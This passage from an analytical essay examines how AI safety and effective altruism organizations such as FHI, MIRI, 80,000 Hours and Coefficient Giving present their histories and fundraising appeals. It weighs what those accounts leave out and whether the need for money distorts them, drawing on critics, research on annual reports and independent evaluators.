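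By the end of April the organizers had announced a tenth camp. Ellen later wrote that donors "got us out of a pickle", and that the camp had found money for the salaries it owed as well as for the next edition. The warning may still have been accurate, since it probably brought in some of the donations. The organizers had also promised to refund donors if the total fell below a stated sum, so they risked losing the donations if they were bluffing.

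A warning like this is hard to repeat. The appeal for the eleventh camp was titled *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (Remmelt, 2025). In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen listed what each sum would pay for, from help with ten projects ($15,000) to stipends for 40 projects ($300,000). When a reader asked whether stipends accounted for most of the cost, Linsefors calculated that they made up 76 percent of the largest budget. The camp raised $45,115, enough to run 25 projects without stipends.

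## Anniversary accounts and official histories

Few AI safety groups have published a true anniversary account. More often, the official account of a group's whole history is a short "history" or "about" page. A writer can leave a setback out of a history written ten years later, because hardly anyone is still waiting for an explanation.

The management scholars Roy Suddaby, William Foster and Chris Quinn Trank (2010) call this kind of writing "rhetorical history", the strategic use of the past to persuade the people an organization depends on. Such a history can be accurate in every sentence and still serve a present purpose through where it starts and which events it includes.

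The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* is a timeline, while Coefficient Giving's *Our History* and the "about" page of 80,000 Hours are short narratives. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports a panel discussion at a research centre in Cambridge. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is a history of the Oxford institute, about 90 pages long. Sandberg had worked there almost from the start, and the institute had just closed.

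| Organization | Founding problem | Early difficulty | Milestones | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Academic funders avoided big questions about humanity's future | Three salaried researchers besides the director | *Superintelligence* in 2014, about 40 staff at its peak | Oxford closes it in 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Too little research on global catastrophes | Shortage of money, talent and reputation | Papers in *Nature* journals, policy advice | A respected field |
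| Future of Life Institute | Not stated | None mentioned | Conferences, grants, the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training | A new position statement on AI |
| Coefficient Giving | A rich couple wanted to know how to give well | None mentioned | Independence in 2017, over $4 billion directed by mid-2025 | Adviser to many donors |
| 80,000 Hours | Career advice ignored the question of impact | Began as a part-time project | Over 3,000 changed careers | A focus on AI |

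Only the two university centres dwell on early neglect. Sandberg recalls "sneers of derision" at topics that later became respectable, and one of CSER's first researchers had worried that people would dismiss it as "flakey doom-mongering". Both memories are believable, but they make later success look like vindication. Some ideas that people sneer at turn out to be wrong, and those are less suited to anniversary accounts.

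### Choosing a birthday

Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* page includes the opening of Berger's report on 2023, in which he wrote that Open Philanthropy would be "either seven, ten, or thirteen years old" in 2024, depending on whether its age is measured from its independence, the adoption of its name or the start of GiveWell Labs. A year later, Berger chose the date of the name and summed up a "first decade" of learning, as the organization was turning to new donors. The history page starts in 2011, with GiveWell Labs.

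CSER held its tenth-anniversary panel in December 2021, counting from a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between two of its founders, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn. Sandberg dates the centre itself to 2012. The founding date of 80,000 Hours is also unclear. Its founders gave their first lecture in February 2011, but the encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours* dates the founding to July and says the organization was called High Impact Careers for about a year. Todd remembers choosing the present name that autumn, which fits better with a press launch in November. These differences are minor, but they show that even the dates in a long account can depend on someone's choice or memory.

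### 80,000 Hours without the bankers

On its about page, 80,000 Hours says that its founders, Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, doubted the usual advice to become a teacher, doctor or charity worker. They wondered about going into research or joining a political campaign. After they presented their ideas in a lecture, several listeners changed their plans, and some asked them to start an organization.

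Todd gave a fuller account in the podcast interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022. Between 20 and 25 people heard the lecture, and perhaps six of them completely changed careers. MacAskill argued in his half that earning to give could do much more good than working for a nonprofit. Todd covered research, government and advocacy in the other half, which by his account nobody remembered. For the press launch, the group claimed that bankers who donated could do more good than doctors or charity workers. MacAskill got onto one of Britain's biggest radio programmes at such short notice that the team wrote most of the website overnight.

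The coverage was so effective that, until about 2015 or 2016, many people thought 80,000 Hours was only about earning to give. Todd called this "a big cost", and his interviewer and colleague, Rob Wiblin, called it "our original sin". The about page mentions research and politics as careers the founders considered, but leaves out banking, the one that made them famous. But it links to a podcast in which Todd tells the founding story, and someone looking for a job in AI safety has little use for an argument 80,000 Hours stopped emphasizing a decade ago.

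The about page also leaves out FTX. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said that FTX's collapse had led to a long period of interim leadership, which ended in January 2024. The podcast interview took place five months before the collapse, so Todd could not have discussed it. But Wiblin recorded his introduction more than a year after the interview and said only that "a fair bit has happened since then".

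80,000 Hours also gives a figure on its about page without the history behind it. Beside figures for early 2026, it says that over 3,000 people have told it they significantly changed their career plans. It had already recorded more than 3,000 plan changes by November 2017, about half of them at its lowest rating. Either it now counts more strictly or nobody has updated the figure for years. If the figure is old, more people have probably changed plans since, and many of the changes it counts were smaller than "significantly" suggests.

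### Coefficient Giving's history leaves out AI

Coefficient Giving's history of itself does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". It lists farm animal welfare, scientific research, pandemic preparedness and global aid policy among the areas the organization expanded into, and mentions "global catastrophic risks" but names only pandemics. Yet AI risk had been a major priority for the organization since 2016, and technical AI safety alone received about 15 percent of the money it directed in 2025. The history also omits effective altruism, the movement that supplied many of the organization's ideas and grantees, and the $30 million grant to OpenAI.

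The page also leaves out Karnofsky, who ran the organization for years, but it doesn't mention Berger either, so the author may simply have kept names to a minimum. The omission of AI is harder to explain. The page may be for donors interested in lead poisoning or economic growth, the subjects of the two funds it names, and a history full of AI might put them off. Embarrassment is a less likely explanation, since Berger had boasted about the early AI grants in his 2025 letter.

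Coefficient Giving also writes that "from the beginning" it wanted to build a model that could eventually help donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) called this a "longstanding goal" when announcing the new name. It may well have been one, but Karnofsky had given outreach to other donors low priority in his plans for 2018 and 2019. In the history, the goal reads like the purpose of the whole project, although it received no serious attention for years.

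The history similarly omits the organization's delay in working on lead poisoning. It presents the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which followed that delay, as a milestone in attracting other donors. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna said that her organization had identified lead as a possible focus in 2019 and then been slow to act, and that "those are years we can't get back". Berger had also admitted the delay in an annual report.

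### Who paid for the first AI safety grants?

On its timeline, the Future of Life Institute says that in 2015 it established the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for keeping AI safe and beneficial, but it doesn't say where the money came from. Its notice of 15 January 2015, cited in the encyclopedia article *Future of Life Institute*, was headlined "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial". The institute's first-anniversary post, *Happy Birthday, FLI!*, appeared within months and doesn't mention the gift. It thanks everyone who had given "advice, hard work and resources" and offers a video of highlights.

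Musk has since founded his own AI company, and Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that his enthusiasm became "a reputational hazard" for FHI. The Future of Life Institute may prefer not to remind readers of him, but the timeline names no donors at all, so a general rule against naming them would explain his absence equally well. Sandberg also leaves Musk out when he reports that FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from the same round, although he describes most of the institute's other large grants in detail.

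None of the timeline's 31 entries describes a setback. The entry on the 2023 letter says that it "sparks a global debate" about rapid AI development, but omits that developers went on to train larger models anyway. The timeline also leaves out the institute's early struggles. It opens with a launch event at MIT, while Future of Life Institute's *About us* mentions that volunteers coordinated by co-founder Victoria Krakovna first ran the organization.

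### Shared credit

According to its anniversary account, CSER grew out of the taxi conversation and a later meeting with the astronomer Martin Rees. Sandberg gives more credit to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at FHI who was "instrumental in making it real" and became its first executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh sat on the anniversary panel, but the write-up doesn't mention that he came from FHI. The versions are compatible, since the three founders could have had the idea for the centre while Ó hÉigeartaigh did much of the work of setting it up.

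The same achievement often appears in several histories. Sandberg calls Overcoming Bias, a blog that FHI helped start in 2006, a seed of LessWrong, and the Singularity Institute had counted LessWrong among its own milestones. He also lists *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's readiness for extreme risks, among FHI's policy work. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published that report, and CSER hosts it. Anyone who added up the achievements in these histories would count some two or three times. Sandberg partly guards against this by conceding that FHI was often not the only early actor, and that outside associates sometimes did most of the work of building a field.

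Host universities can claim even more. The University of Cambridge writes in *Existential risk* that CSER's work "has led governments, policymakers and artificial intelligence (AI) businesses worldwide" to pay more attention to existential risk and to introduce measures against it. CSER's own panel was more cautious. Rees thought Covid had helped people take the subject seriously, and the write-up concludes only that researchers had done good work and that people were listening.

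### How Sandberg told the end of FHI

Sandberg didn't need to ask for money, because the institute had closed. He called his report an "epitaph" and warned that it was neither unbiased nor complete. He included details that would look odd in a fundraising appeal, such as that FHI renewed only about 30 percent of first contracts and left a large part of its £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy unspent.

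Sandberg blamed FHI's closure mainly on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". From 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and in late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Under "Where we failed", Sandberg admitted that "we did not invest enough in university politics", that FHI had communicated badly with the rest of the university several times, and that it had kept its informal structure for too long.

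Ough's article in the magazine *Asterisk* gives examples of some of these failures. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder and director, spent little time on relations with the faculty. The university reprimanded staff for travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty had to pay the bill for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

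Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

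Sandberg doesn't mention the letter in his history of FHI's final years or his list of failures. He attributes the loss of leading researchers to the hiring freeze and writes of what "we" failed to do. Loyalty or a reluctance to publish details of a colleague's resignation could explain the omission. But Sandberg also wrote a section of advice for readers who want to start a similar institute. They would learn that someone should have looked after the faculty, but not that a senior colleague had blamed the director for neglecting it.

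Ough interviewed people who disagreed with one another, so his article is a useful check, but it is not fully independent. *Asterisk* gets money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's biggest donor. The university gave Ough only the general statement it had already issued, so the article's account of the university's position comes mostly from former FHI staff.

### Lost detail or selective memory?

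Many omissions from a long account have innocent reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Highlights* for 2017 include a workshop on the ethics of value alignment, which the timeline leaves out, as any short history probably would. A Centre for the Study of Existential Risk progress report covering the months after September 2019 lists AI among four research areas, but the anniversary panel spent most of its detailed discussion on biological risks and climate change. One panellist was a synthetic biologist, and the panel met during a pandemic. People also leave organizations and forget what happened. Wiblin wanted to record Todd's memories because his own were getting worse every year, and he noticed that he felt more nostalgic as events became more distant.

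Recent events get too much space for similarly mundane reasons. The Future of Life Institute's timeline has seven entries for the first half of 2024, one for all of 2022 and four for the institute's first three years. Someone probably added entries while the events still felt important.

A good way to test an omission is to look at the smaller things the author kept. The Future of Life Institute's account includes a short-fiction contest, so lack of space can't explain why it omits Musk's $10 million gift, though a rule against naming donors could. Coefficient Giving's account includes global aid policy but not AI, and no obvious rule explains that. Another test is whether the missing fact would have embarrassed the organization. Musk's gift was a triumph in 2015, and Coefficient Giving is proud of its AI grants, so in both cases the author may have been thinking about what today's readers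 want to hear. The delay on lead and Cotton-Barratt's letter are more embarrassing, so their absence is more suspicious.

Claims of continuity are easier to test, because readers can compare them with what the organization wrote at the time. 80,000 Hours now says that AI has been its top-ranked problem since 2016. In 2020, it complained that readers thought it was more focused on AI than it was. The two statements are compatible but give very different impressions. MIRI's one-sentence summary of its first two decades played down a bigger change. Organizations can also use the past to show that they have changed, as CFAR did in 2025 when it told donors how far it had moved from its old methods.

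Sandberg thought FHI's goals had "remained fairly clear" throughout, and he made this unusually easy to check by reprinting eight versions of its mission statement from 2005 to 2020 in an appendix, with links to archived copies of the website. He called one version "blander" and another "boastful". Readers may see more change across the eight versions than he did. The earliest was about how technology might "change human beings", which fits the institute's early work on human enhancement, and by 2017 the aim was "to ensure a long flourishing future".

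## Does the need for money distort these accounts?

An organization that depends on donations has a reason to make its year look good. Between 2017 and 2019, three writers who knew the effective altruism and AI safety communities well argued that the need for money does more harm than making the tone flattering. Ben Hoffman thought organizations were treating donors' trust as proof that they deserved more of it. Sarah Constantin thought they put growth ahead of candour, and Jessica Taylor thought financial incentives favoured people who predicted powerful AI soon. None of the three was writing mainly about annual reviews, but their criticisms all apply to those reviews.

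### Trust as a track record

Ben Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) criticizes how GiveWell, his former employer, measured its own impact. GiveWell had earned its reputation by asking what charities achieved for each dollar, but it tracked its own impact by counting website visits and the money people gave on its advice, which mostly show how much people trust GiveWell. It then relied on its reputation to start GiveWell Labs, where results were harder to check. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell Labs, went further by granting OpenAI $30 million mainly to gain influence there. In Hoffman's view, each step used past trust to justify a request for more, and nobody had measured the benefits. He calls this a kind of confidence game, though he doesn't accuse anyone of fraud.

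Hoffman's best evidence is VillageReach, a charity that helped to deliver vaccines in Mozambique. GiveWell estimated that it could save a life for $1,000 and moved over $2 million to it, enough to save about 2,000 lives at that rate. On its page about the charity, GiveWell said it had dropped the recommendation in 2011 because VillageReach had limited room for more funding. When Hoffman asked by email, GiveWell told him it had also found problems with the expansion and reasons to doubt its original conclusion about the pilot programme. GiveWell still counted the $2 million on its impact page without mentioning any of this.

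GiveWell had disclosed its doubts on its blog in March 2012, writing that a second look at the evidence had raised "significant questions", and at least one donor had noticed. But people who later read only the permanent pages would not have learned of these doubts. Similarly, MIRI wrote frankly about its failed research programme in a 2020 post but barely mentioned the programme in its appeal five years later.

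When Hoffman posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that GiveWell had earned its credibility by publishing its reasoning and letting readers judge it. The commenter argued that readers who find the reasoning good can expect GiveWell to choose better than they would, even without proof of results. Hoffman answered that making an audit easy is not the same as carrying one out.

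They also argued about bed nets. Hoffman had criticized GiveWell for no longer following malaria rates where the Against Malaria Foundation handed out nets. A commenter replied that malaria rates rise and fall for many reasons, which is why researchers run randomized trials. Since the trials had already shown that nets work, the commenter argued, noisy field data should not outweigh them. Hoffman thought an effect large enough to show up in trials should usually show up across a whole country too, and he had seen no calculation showing otherwise.

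The commenter made the stronger argument, but AI safety groups can't use it in their own defense. No randomized trial shows that a MIRI theorem or a CFAR workshop makes AI safer, so Hoffman's charge fits them better than it fits GiveWell. Some of them also counted one another's growth as success, as CFAR did with alumni who joined MIRI. Such counts mean little if the work that this growth supports doesn't achieve much.

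Outsiders sometimes checked the organizations' claims, as when Open Philanthropy sent MIRI's papers to professors or Cotra followed up 80,000 Hours' best cases. A funder who insisted on proof that a group had prevented a catastrophe would never fund anyone. Hoffman's more modest demand, that organizations check their old forecasts, is reasonable and would take fairly little effort.

He also objected to the marketing of EA Funds, a Centre for Effective Altruism service that let donors have an expert choose charities for them. All the first fund managers worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. In April 2017 a page on Giving What We Can's website recommended the funds as "the highest impact option for donors", later changed to "for most donors". One defender on LessWrong predicted that managers would report their successes and failures, and that donations would fall if the funds did badly.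 About a year later another commenter looked for a track record and found only lists of grants and amounts. A year is too short to judge many grants, but the managers could at least have written down what they expected.

Hoffman himself quoted from memory a marketing email about the funds and wrongly attributed it to 80,000 Hours, whose newsletter had not mentioned them. He withdrew the passage when Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pointed out the error.

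### Growth ahead of candour

*EA Has A Lying Problem* (Constantin, 2017) collects online remarks by prominent effective altruists. One was Benjamin Todd, then head of 80,000 Hours, who had commented on criticism of the Giving What We Can pledge to give away 10 percent of one's income. He thought a public reply might bring little benefit, because it would not directly help with growth or fundraising and donors with questions could simply ask. He suggested that critics show their posts to an organization before publishing. He also wanted to hold criticism to a higher standard than praise, because people remember criticism even after it is disproved.

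Constantin's other main examples were about promises and evidence. Wiblin favoured a loose reading of the pledge, partly because more people would then take it. Jacy Reese defended an estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators of how well pro-vegetarian leaflets work. In one of the studies behind it, one of 486 students became vegetarian. In another, people who received leaflets ate no less meat than a control group. Reese agreed that the estimate had serious problems but called the evidence weak, not absent. Constantin replied that a made-up reason to support a charity is a lie.

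Wiblin's reading of the pledge affects how to interpret a total that donors saw. Giving What We Can once advertised $112.8 million in pledges from 291 members, or about $388,000 each over a lifetime, although it expected only about half of them to keep giving. It defended the total by saying that "pledged" means pledged, and that it had never offered the figure as an estimate of its impact. That defence is literally correct, but a reader who took the total as a forecast would have expected far too much money.

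Constantin (2017) soon withdrew part of the charge in *Response to criticism*. She conceded that none of the remarks she had quoted were lies, that she had exaggerated for effect, and that she had made Todd sound far more extreme than he was. Todd had told her that 80,000 Hours welcomed criticism and published its mistakes, and that he wanted critics to check their facts, not to ask for permission. She praised the mistakes page but stood by her reading of Wiblin. She also defended picking out bad examples as a way to draw attention to a possible trend.

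Other reactions were mixed. Raemon (2017), in *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, roughly agreed with Constantin's main points but thought her essay lacked the cooperative spirit she asked of others. Hoffman, in *Between honesty and perjury*, defended her, arguing that people can't get anything done in the long run without reliable sources of information. In a comment that Nathan Young quoted when he reposted the essay in 2022 as *EA has a lying problem*, Holly Elmore complained that all the evidence came from Facebook and forum posts. Elmore then asked whether it might be better to persuade "easy marks" to make life-saving donations than to persuade fewer people more respectfully. Constantin took comments like this as a sign that her examples were not isolated.

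A few informal remarks can't show how a movement writes its reports, and another commenter noted that people had challenged each remark at the time. But Todd's double standard would skew the public record even if everyone were honest. If an organization deserves equal amounts of praise and criticism, but people publish all the praise and only half the criticism, readers will see twice as much praise as criticism.

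Constantin herself exaggerated because she thought the issue was important, even though she wasn't raising money. Staff at an AI safety group believe that far more is at stake, so they might overstate their case even if one donor funded them permanently.

### Money for near predictions

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019) that people who say powerful AI is close tend to get more funding, just as entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects do. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The project won 1.3 billion euros, though many people already considered it a failure by 2013.

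Taylor also described a conversation about a group that believed human-level AI might arrive soon. The group kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them could help someone build the AI sooner. The other person called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. Taylor found the reaction refreshing and thought the other person had gone straight to the most likely conclusion.

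Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that Taylor meant MIRI, but that doesn't fit very well with MIRI's published case for secrecy, which did not assume that powerful AI was close. Even so, Taylor had identified a real problem for donors, because an honest group with dangerous knowledge and a dishonest group with none would give them the same explanation for secrecy.

One LessWrong commenter objected that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. It would be unfair to call one political party a scam because family loyalty and advertising win it support, without asking whether they also help the other party. People can also have selfish reasons to predict slow progress. A researcher may want to look sober, and a funder may not want to admit that its earlier grants were too cautious.

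*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later post, makes almost the opposite complaint to Taylor's. It accuses Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism of having had bad timelines and underweighted the danger, and claims that these beliefs controlled funding and crowded out saner ones. The post invites readers to refute the charge, so it is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. But if it is right, a group that wanted Open Philanthropy's money had reason to sound less alarmed.

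Taylor's conclusion has also held up poorly. Berger has conceded that people who expected rapid progress forecast it better than he did. Her point about incentives could still be right, because a biased forecaster can make a correct forecast, but donors who dismissed every urgent appeal as salesmanship would have made a serious mistake.

### What research on other annual reports has found

Management researchers have studied self-serving reports in much larger samples. In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), Bettman and Weitz analysed how companies explained their results in 181 letters to shareholders from 1972 and 1974. Companies blamed outside, temporary or uncontrollable causes for bad results more often than they credited them for good results.

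Bettman and Weitz also tried to find out why. Managers may want to look good, or they may sincerely blame outside causes. People plan for success, so when something goes wrong they look for whatever upset the plan, which is often outside the company. Tests of the two explanations gave mixed results. MIRI's explanation of its poor 2019 fundraiser was less one-sided than the typical letter, because it included MIRI's own choices as well as outside causes.

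Two studies of companies reached nearly opposite results on whether readers reward self-serving explanations. Staw, McKechnie and Puffer, in *The Justification of Organizational Performance* (1983), studied 81 shareholder letters and found such explanations at both successful and unsuccessful companies. The explanations were associated with later rises in the share price. In *Mea Culpa* (2004), Lee, Peterson and Tiedens found that people in an experiment thought better of a fictional company when it blamed bad results on things it could control. In the annual reports of 14 real companies over 21 years, explanations of this kind were associated with higher share prices a year later.

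The wording may not have moved the prices in either case. A manager who knows that business is recovering can safely boast or accept blame. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants had no money at risk.

Charities seem to write in much the same way. *Discharging Not-for-profit Accountability* (Dhanani and Connolly, 2012) examined the annual reports and reviews of large British charities and concluded that they mainly served to present the charities' work in a good light. Donors don't necessarily reward better evidence. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2017) tested fundraising letters for Freedom from Hunger, an anti-poverty charity, some of which included scientific evidence that its programme worked. The evidence made no difference to giving overall, but among recent donors, those who had given large sums became more likely to give again, while small donors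 gave less.

MIRI gets most of its money from a few large donors, so by this result it has more reason than most charities to publish evidence. But the evidence Karlan and Wood added to a letter was good news. Neither their experiment nor the one in *Mea Culpa* shows how many donations a charity loses by admitting that its main programme failed, which MIRI would have needed to know in December 2020.

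### Explanations other than money

An overly positive account may have been slanted to please donors, but there are other possible explanations. Each of the main ones would produce a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What these organizations did |
|---|---|---|
| Need for money | Bad news is mildest in appeals and franker when money is safe | MIRI's 2025 appeal left out its failed programme, but CFAR's appeal that month was full of self-criticism |
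| Sincere optimism | Private forecasts are as rosy as public ones | Soares correctly expected lukewarm reviews in 2016, then expected exciting results that did not come |
| Secrecy for safety | Accounts are vague about risky research and precise about everything else | MIRI scored its published research in detail, but gave few details of its other work in 2024 |
| Survival of optimists | Groups that never found funding made more modest claims | Their unsuccessful pitches are mostly private |
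| Readers who reward candour | Admissions appear in appeals, especially ones that are easy to forgive | Open Philanthropy admitted spending too slowly while inviting new donors |

When donors fund the groups with the highest estimates of their own value, the funded groups' claims will tend to be inflated even if nobody is biased. Imagine ten equally good groups that each estimate their value honestly, with errors that follow a bell curve and average zero. If a donor funds the group with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. If the standard deviation is half the true value, the winning group will overstate its value by about 77 percent on average. With only two groups, the average overstatement will be about 28 percent.

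In this example the donor causes the distortion by choosing the highest claim. The groups are already honest, so urging them to be more honest wouldn't help. It would help to discount every estimate according to its uncertainty, as Karnofsky proposed in 2011.

Candour can also attract donations, so a confession in an appeal doesn't prove that money had no influence. The content of the confession is a better guide to that influence. CFAR took a much bigger risk by telling donors about its critics than it would have by admitting to flattering faults, such as having worked too hard or cared too much.

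### MIRI's years with and without an appeal

MIRI provides a rough test because it ran formal fundraisers every year from 2016 to 2019, then none until 2025. If the need for money suppresses bad news, MIRI's frankest statements about its research should date from 2020 to 2024.

| Year | Formal appeal | Main news about MIRI's own research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | Outside reviews that MIRI called "generally negative" |
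| 2017 | Yes | New directions, with a warning that most experiments fail |
| 2018 | Yes | High hopes, and an admission that secrecy would make the work hard to judge |
| 2019 | Yes | Progress "slower than expected" |
| 2020 | No | The main programme had "largely failed" |
| 2021–23 | No | MIRI scaled its research back while it looked for a new strategy |
| 2024 | No | Research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly" |
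| 2025 | Yes | No verdict on the old research |

The two harshest verdicts, in 2020 and 2024, both come from years without an appeal. That fits the theory, but half of the ten years had no appeal. If two harsh verdicts fell in different years at random, the chance that both would land in years without one is

5/10 × 4/9 ≈ 22 percent

This probability is far too high to rule out coincidence, and small changes to the table make the pattern weaker still. If the 2019 disappointment counts as a third harsh verdict, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong 50 percent of the time. The classification of 2024 is also doubtful. MIRI ran no formal fundraiser that year, but it wrote that one of its goals in posting the update was "to solicit donations" and hear what potential donors thought. It wanted an early sign of whether they would fund its new strategy. Moving 2024 to the other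 column leaves one harsh verdict on each side, and chance alone would produce a pattern at least that favorable to the theory 67 percent of the time.

The bad news could instead have prevented the appeal, since the programme's failure had left MIRI without firm plans to present to donors in 2020. The table would then look the same even if MIRI never softened anything for donors. The years without an appeal are also consecutive, so anything else that changed after 2019, such as the pandemic or faster progress in AI, could explain the difference.

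The 2024 verdict was also useful for fundraising because it supported MIRI's new strategy. MIRI told readers that the basic case for that strategy was "a lot simpler and less technical" than the old one.

The table also suggests that the need for money makes organizations report more, which the critics mostly overlooked. MIRI's appeals contain budgets, hiring figures and targets that readers can check years later. In 2024, when it had no urgent need for money, it gave far less detail. An organization that never had to ask for money might write more honestly, but it might also write very little.

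### Independent comparisons

A donor who distrusts an organization's own account can look for someone who has compared it with the organization's output. For several years the most thorough comparisons came from Larks, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong who published a review of AI safety research and charities every December from 2016 to 2021. Each review discussed each group's papers from that year alongside its budget and reserves. Larks wrote the final choice of where to donate in a simple cipher to encourage readers to make up their own minds first.

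Judging groups by their publications suits those that publish, and it gave MIRI little credit for work it kept secret. That is fair given donors' uncertainty about such work, but a group with valuable secret results would look the same as a group with none. The method also favours centres such as CHAI over groups that run workshops or try to influence governments.

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher, published two evaluations. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he checked whether the recipients of small grants made two or three years earlier had done what the fund hoped. This was close to the audit that Hoffman had wanted. For some grants he found too little information to judge. His *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* covered nine groups, including 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and LessWrong.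 As the title indicates, he spent limited time on each, and he relied heavily on what the groups had published about themselves.

Larks and Sempere's budgets for the next year did not depend on the groups they assessed, which was their main advantage over the groups' own staff. But they belonged to the same small community and would meet, online or at conferences, the people they criticized. An outside evaluator would be freer to be harsh but would need a long time to learn the subject, as Open Philanthropy's professors showed in 2016.

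*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has advised SFF on its grants, is probably the nearest recent successor. He describes a large number of organizations, many of them in AI safety, and states how confident he is that each could use more money well. This helps donors who are deciding where to give in December. But he mainly compares groups' present prospects, whereas Larks compared a year's spending with a year's research and Sempere compared old hopes with results. Larks has not published an edition since 2021, so the most regular outside comparison stopped before MIRI changed its strategy, 80,000 Hours grew and CFAR was revived.
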